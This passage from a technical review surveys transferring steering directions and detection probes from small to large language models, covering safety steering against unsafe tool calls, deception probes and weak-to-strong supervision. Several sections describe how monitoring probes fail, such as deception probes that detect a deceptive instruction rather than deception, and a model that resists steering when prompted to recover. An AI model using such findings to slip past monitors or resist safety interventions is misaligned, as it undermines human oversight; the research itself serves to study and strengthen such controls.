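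A direction computed from shuffled labels can still affect whether a model calls a tool. Suppose four requests have activations (8, 1), (6, −1), (2, 1) and (0, −1), and the first number determines whether the model calls a tool. It does so for the first two requests, so the correct labels are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the direction, scaled to length 1, is (1, 0). Shuffling the labels to 1, 0, 1 and 0 gives (0.71, 0.71), which moves the first number 71% as far. Shuffling them to 0, 1, 0 and 1 gives (−0.71, −0.71), which moves it the wrong way. Because the activations differ mostly in their first number, a weighted sum of them can easily point along that axis whatever the labels are. A random direction in thousands of dimensions would almost certainly be nearly perpendicular to that axis.

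Shuffled labels can therefore produce a large effect, with chance determining whether unsafe calls rise or fall. The results from the other models fit this explanation. With the safe sign, the shuffled direction raised unsafe calls by 6.78 points in Ministral-3-14B and made almost no difference in Llama-3.1-8B. The correct labels seem to add something in the 70-billion-parameter model too, because the transported direction reduced unsafe calls by 17.65 points more than the shuffled one, with an adjusted interval of 5.58 to 29.00. But Bonás and colleagues tried only one shuffle per model. A hundred shuffles would show how often a direction with no information about behaviour reduces unsafe calls by 35 points. Shuffling the labels in the small model and then mapping the resulting direction to the larger one would test transfer more directly.

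The researchers computed the direction for "any tool call" from the same harmful requests, but replaced the judge's verdict with a record of whether the response contained a call. In the three small models, its cosine similarity with the direction for unsafe calls was above 0.99. In the two larger models with results, it had nearly the same effects as the native direction, including on benign accuracy. A team could therefore skip the judge and just check for calls. But this also means that the labels show which harmful requests a model acts on, without separating harmful actions from harmless ones.

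The direction may therefore affect tool calling in general. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports such a direction, which still affected whether a model called a tool when the researchers applied it to new tasks and interfaces. But if PRISM's directions worked only this way, they should also have reduced legitimate calls.

### The cost to legitimate tool use

The benign tasks come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which checks whether a model chose the right function and arguments. At the selected strengths, accuracy changed by between −2.84 and +1.20 points across all models and both signs. When the larger models were steered towards safety, accuracy fell by 0.77 points in Ministral and did not change in Llama. These are net changes, so they can understate how many answers changed. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering with the native direction at −4 broke 35 correct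 answers and fixed 12 wrong ones. The model still called a tool in 903 of the 914 tasks, compared with 911 before steering.

This loss is much smaller than the one Gupta and colleagues found when they steered hard along the chat refusal direction. The difference is partly because PRISM's selection rule excluded any steering strength that lowered benign accuracy by more than five points during development, while Gupta and colleagues also report strengths that such a rule would have rejected.

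Steering may also be less likely to disrupt the benign tasks. They all require a tool, and unsteered Llama-3.1-70B got 96% of them right. On the benign prompts that Gupta and colleagues used, some of which a model could answer without a tool, the same model made a call only 83% of the time before steering. Steering away from tools should have more effect on prompts where the model was less certain to call one. The leaderboard tasks are also in English, while the safety test covers five languages.

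A company deploying the intervention could test it better with legitimate requests that resemble the harmful ones, such as using the same candidate tool to filter applicants by a required licence. If the steered model tended to refuse any request to process candidates, the leaderboard tasks might not reveal it.

### How much depends on the judge

PRISM uses another language model to judge whether a call advances a harmful request. DeepSeek V4 Flash was the judge for the main results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.5 then judged every Llama-3.1-70B response that contained a candidate call. They disagreed on 561 of the 952 responses.

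| Judge | Unsafe, no steering | Unsafe, steered | Change in points | Share of unsafe calls removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.62% | 15.00% | −38.62 | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 48.36% | 13.02% | −35.15 | 73% |
| Grok 4.5 | 18.25% | 5.88% | −12.38 | 68% |

The reduction ranges from 12.38 to 38.62 percentage points, depending on the judge. The last column, calculated from the two rates, varies much less, with steering removing roughly 70% of what each judge counted as unsafe. However, the judges' ratings differ on how unsafe the model was before steering, and that matters more to someone deciding whether the steered model is safe enough to use.

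No human checked the PRISM labels. For the original benchmark, one author labelled 83 Portuguese cases and agreed with the judge on harmfulness in 89% of them, but that judge was o4-mini, a different model. Claude and Grok disagreed less often on Ministral-3-14B, differing on 3 of 33 sampled responses, and the reduction was 7 to 10 points under all three judges.

### Layers, selection and executed actions

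The two Llama layers (26 of 32 and 78 of 80) sit at different relative depths, about 84% and 99%. The map between them was also the least accurate of the three, with a normalised error of 0.595 on new benign text, compared with 0.252 for Ministral. Yet the transported direction lowered unsafe calls by 35.15 points in the large model, more than the 26.51-point drop from the original direction in the small model.

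Steering so close to the output may affect how a response begins more than how the model assesses the request. Opening with a tool call or with a sentence of prose can determine the rest of the response. Similarly, Sinii and colleagues found that the word "To" accounted for most of the effect of last-layer steering in mathematics. Nobody has tested this explanation for Llama-3.1-70B. Comparing the probability of the first token with and without steering would be a simple first test.

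Bonás and colleagues chose both the layers and the strengths based on the larger models' responses, so they still had to observe the target's behaviour when transferring the direction. They had also seen earlier results on the test scenarios before producing the final figures, which they caution are not an independent replication.

They measured executed actions only in the small models, using SODA, a benchmark introduced in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), where tools operate on a simulated environment and return results to the model. Across 400 tasks, the native direction lowered the share of tasks with a harmful executed action from 59.50% to 41.75% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Ministral-3-8B, the share fell by 2 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. Both reductions are smaller than those for proposed calls in the same models (26.51 and 6.01 points), but the tasks also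 differ. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* also reports that models are least safe at the start of a conversation and become safer after completing ordinary tasks. PRISM's main test puts each harmful request at the start, so a transported direction may have fewer unsafe calls to prevent later in a working session.

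## Does transfer hold as the size gap grows, and what does it cost?

PRISM's largest step was from 8 to 70 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues went from 0.5 to 7 billion. *VERS*, a single-author preprint by Vitenko (2026), covers a much wider gap. It applies a direction from Qwen3-1.7B to three larger Qwen3 models, the largest with 235 billion parameters. The experiment is useful here only as evidence about scale, because the direction is not a safety intervention. It makes a model re-check its own reasoning less often, and a safety team might well want more re-checking.

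Even the gap in scale is smaller than it looks from the model names. The two largest targets, 30B-A3B and 235B-A22B, are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token (3 billion and 22 billion, respectively). The largest target therefore has 138 times as many parameters as the source but uses only 13 times as many per token, about the same ratio as in Huang and colleagues' test.

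### A direction built from edited descriptions

Qwen3 models write out their reasoning before they answer, and often interrupt it with paragraphs that begin with "Wait" or "But". To find a direction that reduces these interruptions, Vitenko trained one model to describe activations from Qwen3-1.7B in English and another to rebuild activations from the descriptions. Each description ends with a prediction of the text to come.

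Vitenko then took one correct solution to a competition problem and found 35 paragraph breaks where the next paragraph opened with doubt. At each break, a fixed text predicting that the solution simply continues replaced the description's original prediction. The edited and original descriptions give two rebuilt activations, and the direction N is the average of the 35 differences between them, with each difference and the final average scaled to length 1. Steering adds N at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens:

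h′ = h + a · |h| · N

At strength a = 1, the added vector is as long as the activation itself.

The transfer maps were fitted by ridge regression on about 46,700 pairs of activations for each target, taken about 70% of the way through both models. An activation in Qwen3-1.7B has 2,048 numbers, so there are far too many pairs for the map to fit exactly. Exact fits made some of Huang and colleagues' results uninformative. The fitting texts include web pages and both models' reasoning, so they cover the behaviour the direction changes. Chen and colleagues' experiment lacked this coverage for Greek because its text was mostly English.

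### The same saving at every size

Vitenko tested all four models on 400 problems from MATH, a set of school competition problems, with four answers to each.

| Model | Strength | Tokens saved | Accuracy, no steering | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B (source) | 1.0 | 30.2% | 90.2% | −2.1 |
| 8B | 0.75 | 31.9% | 97.8% | −0.1 |
| 30B-A3B | 0.75 | 30.2% | 99.0% | −0.6 |
| 235B-A22B | 1.5 | 35.1% | 99.2% | −0.8 |

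The savings hardly vary with model size, partly because of how Vitenko chose the strengths. A strength qualified if it lowered accuracy on development questions by at most one point and no more than doubled the share of answers that hit the length limit. Vitenko then picked the qualifying strength whose saving was closest to the small model's 48.8% on the same questions. If a larger model responded more strongly, this rule would tend to choose a lower strength. Each model in the table has a usable strength with roughly the same effect, which would not have happened if the transfer had failed, but the direction may still be more powerful in some models than in others.

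Random directions from the small model, converted with the same maps, made answers 6.6% longer in the 8B model and 7.2% longer in 30B-A3B. In 235B-A22B, they made answers to the development questions 3.5% longer. The reduction in answer length therefore depends on which direction is transferred.

Vitenko also computed a difference-of-means direction in the larger models themselves, by comparing activations before ordinary paragraphs with activations before "Wait". It saved 26.7% in the 8B model and 25.9% in 30B-A3B, less than the transported N. N's advantage probably comes from how Vitenko built it rather than from the transfer, because N also beat the difference of means in the small model, where no transfer took place, by 31.3% to 20.1% on a separate set of 500 MATH problems. For 235B-A22B, there is no native direction to compare with.

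### Map, strength and steerability

The effect of a transported direction depends on how much of it the map preserves, how readily the target model responds to steering for that behaviour, and how strongly the team steers. Stronger steering or a more responsive target can hide a poor map.

To measure how much of the effect the map loses, we need to compare two directions built by the same method, one in each model. Vitenko makes this comparison on the same test questions only for the 8B model. The small model's difference of means saved 22.0% after conversion, and the one computed in the 8B model saved 26.7%, so the map lost about a sixth of the effect. On harder problems, the two directions saved 8.7% and 8.8%. In 30B-A3B, the converted difference of means lowered accuracy by at least 1.9 points at every strength tested, so it never qualified. N did qualify, so one direction can evidently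 transfer better than another between the same two models.

Vitenko also rebuilt N by feeding the larger models' own activations into the translation procedure. The rebuilt N had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the transported N, and both saved 49.1% on development questions in the 8B model. This is not a direct test of the map, because the rebuilt N also passes through the small model's translator and the same map, so it would suffer much of the same loss.

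On general text, with every activation scaled to length 1, a linear map predicted 44% of the variation in the 8B model's activations and 50% in 30B-A3B's. A small neural network predicted only slightly more, 47% and 51%, so a better fit may not require a more complicated map.

The effect of N levels off quickly as strength increases. In a separate run on the same 400 problems, the 1.7B model saved 29.8% at strength 0.5 and 32.2% at strength 1. With a curve this flat, small differences in development results can greatly change which strength is selected. The strength of 1.5 selected for 235B-A22B, twice that of the two middle models, is therefore weak evidence that the largest model is harder to steer. The effect probably levels off because later layers rescale activations before using them, so a change in an activation's angle matters more than a change in its length. If N is at right angles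 to the activation, strengths of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 turn it by 27, 45 and 56 degrees, and no strength can turn it by more than 90 degrees.

Too high a strength still does damage. At strength 2, 235B-A22B hit the length limit in 39% of its answers to hard problems. The highest usable strength also depends on the sign. In the 1.7B model, N at strength 1 shortened answers, but −N at the same strength sent 55% of answers to the length limit. A team that uses both signs therefore has to choose a strength for each.

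### Are larger models harder to steer?

Native directions are a better guide here because they involve no map. Billa's study of the Pythia family classes 5 of 23 concepts as steerable at 160 million parameters and 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion, with no increase after 2.8 billion. These counts are predictions rather than measurements of steering, since a concept qualifies by scoring above 10% on the readout test that Billa uses to predict steering. Billa notes that this score tracks the model's own accuracy, so a larger model may pass for more concepts simply because it answers more questions correctly.

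The measured effects were much less regular. From the smallest model to the largest, steering raised the probability of the target word by an average of 0.011, 0.038, 0.022, 0.030 and 0.037. The effect tripled across the family only because it was so small in the smallest model. At 410 million parameters, it was already as large as at 6.9 billion.

Ali and colleagues found the opposite, that the effect on refusal shrinks in larger Llama-2 models, but most of the decline also comes from one step in size, from 7 to 13 billion parameters. Their fitted curve gives peak effects of about 0.21 at 7 billion, 0.09 at 13 billion and 0.08 at 70 billion. They standardised the length of their vectors and left stronger ones for future work, so they measured how models respond to a fixed strength, whereas Vitenko looked for the strength that produces a fixed response. Both results could be right if larger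 models only need stronger vectors to produce the same response.

*AntiPaSTO* (2026), which trains an intervention for honesty, supports that reading. Larger models were harder to steer at its default settings, but the paper attributes this mostly to how much tuning each model received. Only Llama-3.1-8B remained hard to steer after further tuning. The choice of behaviour may matter more than size. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier analyses which found that a steering vector's success is often explained better by the dataset used to compute it than by the model.

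In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) describe a kind of resistance that more tuning may not remove. They steered five models towards topics unrelated to the question, such as body positions when the question was about probability. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes broke off, wrote that it had made a mistake, and gave a better answer while the steering continued. It did this in 3.8% of its answers, compared with less than 1% for Llama-3.1-8B and for Gemma-2 at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Weaker steering of the 70B model is unlikely to explain the difference, because they adjusted the strength for each topic to make first attempts about equally poor.

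They caution that they can't separate the effects of size from those of architecture or training. They also steered the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, 41% of the way through its layers and the others 48% to 62% of the way through, which left the largest model more layers in which to recover.

Llama-3.3-70B's rate of successful recovery rose from 3.8% to 14.8% when the prompt told it to get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic. This increase may worry a safety team more than the original rate, because similar wording in a system prompt could weaken a useful intervention. McKenzie and colleagues warn that this resistance may interfere with beneficial steering. However, a refusal of a harmful request is not off-topic in the way that a list of body positions is. The recovery also seems to depend largely on the text already written, because an unsteered model given an off-topic opening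 corrected itself more often than the steered one did. Whether a model resists a safety direction in this way therefore needs to be tested separately.

### The cost on hard problems

On the 400 MATH problems, steering lowered the larger models' accuracy by less than one point. Vitenko then used 128 harder problems from math competitions, with eight answers per problem. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

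| Model | Tokens saved | Accuracy, no steering | Change in points | Increase in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 14.1% | 50.0% | −7.0 | 14% |
| 8B | 11.1% | 72.7% | −3.2 | 12% |
| 30B-A3B | 11.6% | 76.6% | −5.4 | 23% |
| 235B-A22B | 22.5% | 83.4% | −5.6 | 34% |

The 8B model lost less accuracy than the 1.7B model, but the two largest models' losses differed from the 1.7B model's by no more than the margin of error. Increasing model size therefore does not reliably remove the accuracy loss. The loss does not appear to come from the transfer, because the small model lost the most with its own direction. Directions computed inside the 8B model and 30B-A3B also lowered their accuracy, by 2.4 and 3.9 points, and saved fewer tokens than N. The small model still lost 5.6 points when steered at half strength.

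A simple instruction is sometimes a better choice than steering. Vitenko prompted the 1.7B model to solve the primary-school word problems in GSM8K concisely. Over the full test, the prompt reduced token use by 34.9% with almost no change in accuracy, while steering reduced it by 45.8% but lowered accuracy by 0.82 points. On a subset of 322 questions, which included every question the model had failed at least once in earlier runs, accuracy was 2.8 points higher with the prompt than with steering.

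### Why the easy test missed it

The losses on easier problems are probably small because the model can usually solve those problems without re-checking. Suppose steering spoils a fifth of the answers that depend on a check, on both an easy test and a hard one. If 3 of 100 easy problems and 30 of 100 hard ones depend on a check, accuracy falls by 0.6 points on the easy test and by 6 on the hard one. The high baseline alone doesn't explain the small losses, because a model that scores 99% has plenty of room to fall.

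The small model's results on the 500 MATH problems fit this account. Accuracy changed by 0.0, −0.8, −1.0, −2.0 and −8.2 points across the five difficulty levels, from easiest to hardest. The overall loss was 3.05 points, and about 70% of it came from the hardest level, which has 27% of the questions. A test with fewer hard questions would have shown almost no loss from the same intervention.

Percentage points also make losses near a perfect score look small. 235B-A22B's accuracy on the 400 easier problems fell from 99.2% to 98.4%, so the number of wrong answers roughly doubled.

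Useful checks are so rare that an average over all checks can hide their effect. Vitenko examined 43,539 moments of doubt in the small model's reasoning and asked for the model's current answer before and after each one. The answer went from wrong to right in only 1.8% of cases and stayed right in 41%. In most of the rest, it was wrong both times.

Vitenko tried two ways to preserve the useful checks, but neither improved the trade-off between accuracy and tokens saved. A steering direction computed only from redundant checks was almost identical to one computed from useful checks, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. Switching the steering off whenever a probe predicted a useful check preserved no more accuracy than switching it off at random, and it saved fewer tokens. Vitenko acknowledges that losing necessary checks is only one possible cause of the lower scores on hard problems.

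### Judging a safety intervention by average scores

A safety direction can impair a model in ways that appear only on difficult work, even if it doesn't affect re-checking. Raj (2026) looked for such impairment in *How Far Can You Steer?*, using native directions for the seven behaviours from Panickssery and colleagues, including refusal and corrigibility, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The selection rule accepted a steering strength only if the lower end of the 95% interval for the change in accuracy stayed above −3 points on each of three benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, science questions and everyday reasoning. Of the 55 settings that passed at a nonzero strength, 44 passed again on new questions from the same benchmarks.

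Raj then tested the selected settings on GSM8K, which was not used to select them, and accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 points. The three protected benchmarks are multiple choice, while GSM8K requires several steps of written working. Steering has more chances to cause an error in a long answer, which may be why the loss did not show up during selection.

The estimate is rough because Raj used only 64 GSM8K questions. If steering changes whether a fifth of the answers are correct, the margin of error for a single setting is about 11 points. With a margin that wide, it is unsurprising that only 14 of the 56 individual results showed a clear fall. The average of all 56 is more reliable than any single result, but less precise than an average of 56 independent tests would be, because the results share the same questions and four models.

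A team that wants to know how much its intervention reduces capability should therefore include long tasks that the unsteered model completes only about half the time. It should report results by difficulty and count how many previously correct answers become wrong. The legitimate tool tasks in PRISM may be too easy for this purpose.

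## Do detectors transfer better than steering directions?

Steering can lower a model's accuracy on hard problems, but a probe doesn't, because it leaves the activations unchanged. A team could use a probe to flag answers for review or to decide when to steer. A team that develops a probe in a small model has to convert it for the large one, using a different rule from the one for steering directions.

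### Why a probe moves by a different rule

The transfer map carries a steering direction forward from the source model to the target. To use the source model's probe on the target, we instead have to convert the target's activation back into a source activation and then compute the score. This requires a second map, fitted in the same way but with the two models exchanged:

h_S ≈ M h_T + c

Substituting this into the source model's score wᵀh_S gives

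wᵀh_S ≈ wᵀ(M h_T + c)

wᵀh_S ≈ (Mᵀw)ᵀh_T + wᵀc

The converted probe is therefore Mᵀw, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. The constant wᵀc is the same for every text, so it shifts the threshold without changing the order of the scores.

Suppose a source activation (x, y) corresponds to (x, 10y) in the target, and the source probe w = (1, 1) adds the two numbers. Two texts with source activations (3, 1) and (1, 2) score 4 and 3. Their target activations are (3, 10) and (1, 20). M maps target activations back to the source by dividing the second number by 10, so the transferred probe Mᵀw is (1, 0.1), and the scores are again 4 and 3. If we mapped the probe forward like a steering direction, we would get (1, 10) and scores of 103 and 201, which puts the texts in the wrong order. But the steering direction (1, 1) must become (1, 10), because a change of 1 in the source's second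 number corresponds to a change of 10 in the target's.

Moving a probe from a small model to a large one therefore depends on the map from large to small, which may be easier to fit than the reverse. When Chen and colleagues stitched the Gemma-2 models together, going from 9B to 2B raised the loss much less than going from 2B to 9B. Their language directions show a similar asymmetry. The Greek direction almost always failed when converted from 2B to 9B, but produced Greek in 48% of answers when converted from 9B to 2B. A Greek detector might thus transfer to the larger model even though the Greek steering direction did not, but Chen and colleagues tested probes only in other model families.

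### Why the best detector may steer badly

Even within one model, the direction that best detects a concept can be a poor one to steer with. Suppose the average activations with and without a concept differ by (3, 4). Within each group, the first number has a standard deviation of 1 and the second has a standard deviation of 10. The second number is almost useless for detection because its gap of 4 is small compared with its spread. If both groups follow bell curves, the best linear probe divides each gap by the variance, which gives (3/1, 4/100) = (3, 0.04). This probe scores a random text with the concept above a random text without it 98% of the time. A probe along (3, 4) does so 67% of the time.

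But an activation still has to move by (3, 4) to get from one group's average to the other's. Steering along the probe hardly changes the second number, so it will have little effect if the later layers depend on that number.

Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between these two extremes by adding a constant to every variance before dividing. In the example, adding 1,000 gives (3/1,001, 4/1,100), which points almost the same way as (3, 4). They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it, so 0.5 is chance. The concepts were truthfulness, tested on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, and sentiment, tested on 2,000 Yelp reviews.

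The best probes scored 0.96 to 0.98 at detection, while the difference of means scored 0.60 to 0.89. But when steering for truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference of means at the same side effect on neutral text. In Gemma, the difference of means steered the model even though it was barely better than chance as a detector. Across ten layers in each of the three models, the best steering directions were closer to the difference of means than the best probes were in 59 of 60 cases. In the tool-use results of Bonás and colleagues, a probe direction was also worse for steering, removing only about 40% as many unsafe calls as the transported direction did at the same strength.

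The gap was smaller for sentiment, where the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means. Much of the smaller gap seems to come from computing the directions on full reviews but steering on short openings. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same short texts for both, the steering effect of a direction near the probe end of the range fell from 76–100% of the difference of means' effect to 22–54%. Anyone who converts a good probe and then steers with it may therefore see a weak effect for reasons unrelated to transfer.

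### Twelve comparisons between three models

Sadeghi and Becker converted a probe and a difference of means from each of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B to each of the other two, using maps fitted on neutral text. For probes, they report the share of the native probe's above-chance AUROC that the converted probe keeps. For example, if the native probe scores 0.96 and the converted one 0.87, the share is 0.37/0.46, or 80%.

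They measured steering towards truthfulness by how much it widened the gap in log probability between the true answer and the most likely false one. For sentiment, they measured how far steering shifted the next word after "Overall, the experience was" from negative to positive. The steering columns compare the converted direction with the native one when both have the same small side effect.

| Source and target | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
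|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama to Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen to Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

The probe kept a larger share than the steering direction in 11 of the 12 cases. But nine cases are inconclusive by the criteria that Sadeghi and Becker fixed in advance. They counted a share of at least 80% as strong transfer and one below 50% as weak, and most of the steering results fell in between. Only truthfulness from Llama to Gemma met their standard for a probe that transfers while the steering direction does not. The 12 cases also share three models and two concepts, so they provide much weaker evidence than 12 independent cases would.

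The two kinds of percentage are not directly comparable either, because AUROC can't exceed 1. Suppose a native probe scores 0.97 and conversion removes a third of the separation between the two groups, measured in standard deviations. The AUROC falls only to about 0.895, which still counts as keeping 84%. When Sadeghi and Becker recalculated their results in terms of separation, the converted probes kept 65% to 79% and beat steering in nine cases instead of 11. Probes still did better in all six truthfulness cases, but the sentiment cases were evenly split.

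The maps' poorer fit on the concept texts may also hurt steering more than detection. A probe can use any variation that correlates with the concept, but a steering direction has to change the activations that later layers depend on.

Using the wrong rule can do much more damage than using an imperfect map. Probes that Sadeghi and Becker mapped forward into Gemma performed close to chance, keeping between −10% and 17% of the native performance. In the other eight cases, probes still kept 62% to 87% of it despite the same mistake, so a team could easily overlook the error. Steering directions from Gemma converted with the probe rule had almost no effect on the other two models. Restricting the map to rotations avoids the problem, because both rules then give the same vector. Probes converted with a rotation did about as well as the ordinary converted probes in ten of the 12 cases.

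The three models are close in size and come from different families, so these results are only indirect evidence about moving a probe from a small model to a much larger one. They also don't show a consistent effect of size. From smaller to larger models, truthfulness steering kept 54% of its effect on average and sentiment steering kept 78%. From larger to smaller models, the figures were 62% and 72%. Truthfulness steering transferred almost completely in three pairs, which earlier seemed to favour larger sources, but that result came from directions partway between the probe and the difference of means, and it doesn't hold for the difference of means itself.

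### Probes within a model family

Chen and colleagues transferred probes from smaller to larger models in the same family, though the models were tiny by current standards. They trained probes on Pythia-70M activations for eight text classification tasks, then applied them to Pythia-160M activations mapped into the smaller model's activation space. Averaged over the tasks, the transferred probes were about as accurate as probes trained directly on the larger model.

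They also tested probes that use only one to 50 features from a sparse autoencoder. After conversion, these probes outperformed probes on randomly chosen features in most tasks, but they did poorly on code and language identification. Results in GPT-2 were similar. As with the Greek steering direction, the poor results may come from fitting the maps on mostly English text.

Retraining the probes on the converted features restored their accuracy, so the features still contained the necessary information. But retraining requires labelled activations from the larger model, and a team that has those can train a probe on them directly. Chen and colleagues tested probes in Pythia and GPT-2 but steering in Gemma-2, so their results can't show whether probes or steering directions transfer better within a model family.

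### From a good score to a useful alarm

AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks texts, but a monitor also needs a threshold. The formula for the converted probe gives one by shifting the old threshold by wᵀc. However, ridge regression shrinks the predicted source activations towards their average, so converted scores will tend to vary less than the originals, and the shifted threshold may flag too few texts. A team can instead set the threshold so that the probe flags a chosen share of ordinary requests to the large model, such as 1%, which requires no unsafe examples.

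A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly on rare events. Vitenko trained a native probe on Qwen3-1.7B to predict when the model was about to make a check that would correct its answer, and the probe had an AUROC of 0.84. At a threshold that flagged 10% of paragraph breaks, it caught 37% of these checks, but roughly 98% of its alarms were false because such checks followed only about 0.5% of breaks. Unsafe actions in a well-behaved model may be just as rare, and a converted probe performs somewhat worse than a native one.

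### Does the detector reveal anything about the larger model?

A converted probe can score well by detecting a property of the text that any model would represent, such as whether a review is positive. That property doesn't depend on the model, but safety teams more often want to know about the larger model itself, such as whether it is about to break a rule that the small model would have followed.

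Vitenko tested this difference with the model that describes Qwen3-1.7B's activations in English, the same model that had supplied the steering direction for shorter reasoning. A map converted activations from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B into Qwen3-1.7B's activation space, and the describing model, unchanged, described each one. A second model then turned the descriptions back into activations to test how much information they had retained.

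| Activations recovered from | 8B | 30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of the larger model's activations | 33% | 39% |
| Descriptions of the small model's activations on the same text | 32% | 37% |
| The larger model's activations mapped down and back, without descriptions | 58% | 69% |

Each figure is the share of variation in the larger model's activations that a method recovered, with every activation scaled to length 1. Descriptions of the larger model's activations recovered barely more of this variation than descriptions of the small model's own activations on the same text, so most of what the descriptions contained was available without access to the larger model.

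In a second test, Vitenko gave each larger model and the small model the same text and compared their probabilities of expressing doubt next, at about 964 paragraph breaks for each larger model. If a larger model's descriptions contain information specific to it, they should mention doubt more than the small model's descriptions do wherever the larger model is more likely to express doubt. Three ways of scoring the descriptions gave rank correlations of 0.09 to 0.19 for the 8B model and 0.07 to 0.12 for 30B-A3B, where 0 means no relation. The descriptions therefore contained some information specific to the larger models, but very little.

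Vitenko got better correlations, 0.38 and 0.17, by skipping the descriptions and scoring the mapped activations directly along the steering direction, though 0.17 is still weak. This method is similar to using a converted probe, so a simple probe may preserve more about the larger model than a more elaborate tool that produces readable text.

Sadeghi and Becker's third concept, "unknown", comes closer to testing a probe for the target's own behaviour. They asked each model 4,000 factual questions, collected six answers to each, and trained a probe on the activation before the first answer to predict whether none of the six would be correct. Converted probes kept 89% to 96% of the native probes' performance. When used to steer towards "unknown" on questions where the target had given inconsistent wrong answers, converted directions produced only 30% to 79% of the increase in "I don't know"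 answers that native directions produced. The probe transferred better than the steering direction in all six pairs, including when measured by separation.

The labels in this test come from each model's own answers, but the models found many of the same questions hard. Their agreement on which questions they could answer was 0.56 to 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a model failed to answer correctly, it had already said it didn't know 68% to 92% of the time, so the probe mostly predicts abstention rather than confident error. A useful baseline would be how well the original probe's score on the source model predicts the target's failures. If it predicts them as well as the converted probe does, the team could monitor the large model by running the small one on the same text, without a transfer map.

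### Probes for deception

The same problem matters more for safety when detecting deception. *Rift* (2026) reports that a linear deception probe transfers between model families, and between lies elicited by role-play and lies elicited by a game in which the model tries to make the user believe something false. Results between families became mixed after controlling for answer length, so the probe may partly detect length. The evidence was strongest for transfer between languages. The study does not test whether a probe from a small model works in a much larger one.

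*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found near-perfect AUROC for probes trained separately in models with 4 and 27 billion parameters, but the probes did equally well whether or not the model had deceived anyone. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model may have answered correctly despite a system prompt telling it to deceive. The probes therefore detected the effect of the prompt. A probe converted from one model to another could have the same flaw and still appear to work, since both models had processed the same instruction. The paper also found that the advantage of using activations over text alone grew with model size. If larger models represent deception in ways that depend less on wording, a small model's probe may miss the most important part of that representation.

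*Caught in the Act* (2025) found that deception probes were more accurate in larger models. To test how many separate directions carried the signal, it repeatedly removed the direction a probe used and trained a new probe on what remained. Larger models had tens to hundreds of directions related to deception, while probes in models below 3 billion parameters lost accuracy after far fewer removals. A probe from a very small model may therefore capture only a few of the signals available in a large one. Small models may also be a worse source of examples of deception, since 66.5% of the arguments that Qwen 1.5B wrote when told to deceive counted as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for Qwen 14B.

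A convincing test of small-to-large transfer would give the larger model the same deceptive instruction throughout and check whether the converted probe separates deceptive answers from non-deceptive ones. The converted probe would also need to separate them better than the original probe running on the small model.

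## How does this compare with other ways for a small model to guide a larger one?

A small model can also guide a larger one by labelling its training examples or by adjusting its next-token probabilities as it generates text. Neither method requires converting the small model's activations. Researchers have studied labelling the most because it resembles people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

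### Training on the small model's labels

Developers make models safer partly by training them on human judgements of their answers, which works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, more than anyone could check reliably. To study that situation with existing models, they substituted a small model for the human supervisor and a large one for the system people cannot evaluate.

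They fine-tuned the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, inevitably with some mistakes. They then fine-tuned the large model, which they call the student, on those labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers, and its score is the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

where "weak" is the small model's own score. If the small model scores 60%, the student 78% and the ceiling 90%, the PGR is 18/30, or 0.6. A student that copied every answer of the small model, errors included, would have a PGR of 0.

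The models were all GPT-4 family base models, and the largest was trained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. On 22 language classification tasks, the largest students often had a PGR above 0.5. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to 0 with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were closer in size. On reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of several ChatGPT answers people prefer, the PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. The reward modelling result is the most worrying of the three, because developers use reward models to align the systems they release.

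Burns and colleagues think students can outperform their supervisors because a large model has already learned many tasks in its earlier training, so the labels only have to indicate which task to do. But the student may also learn to predict the supervisor's mistakes. With unlimited examples, it would reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly, giving a PGR of 0. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the reward modelling task often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once.

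To counter this, they added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own prediction, even when the label disagrees. On the language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The added term did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was small. No single method worked on all three kinds of task.

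### Label training in 2025 and 2026

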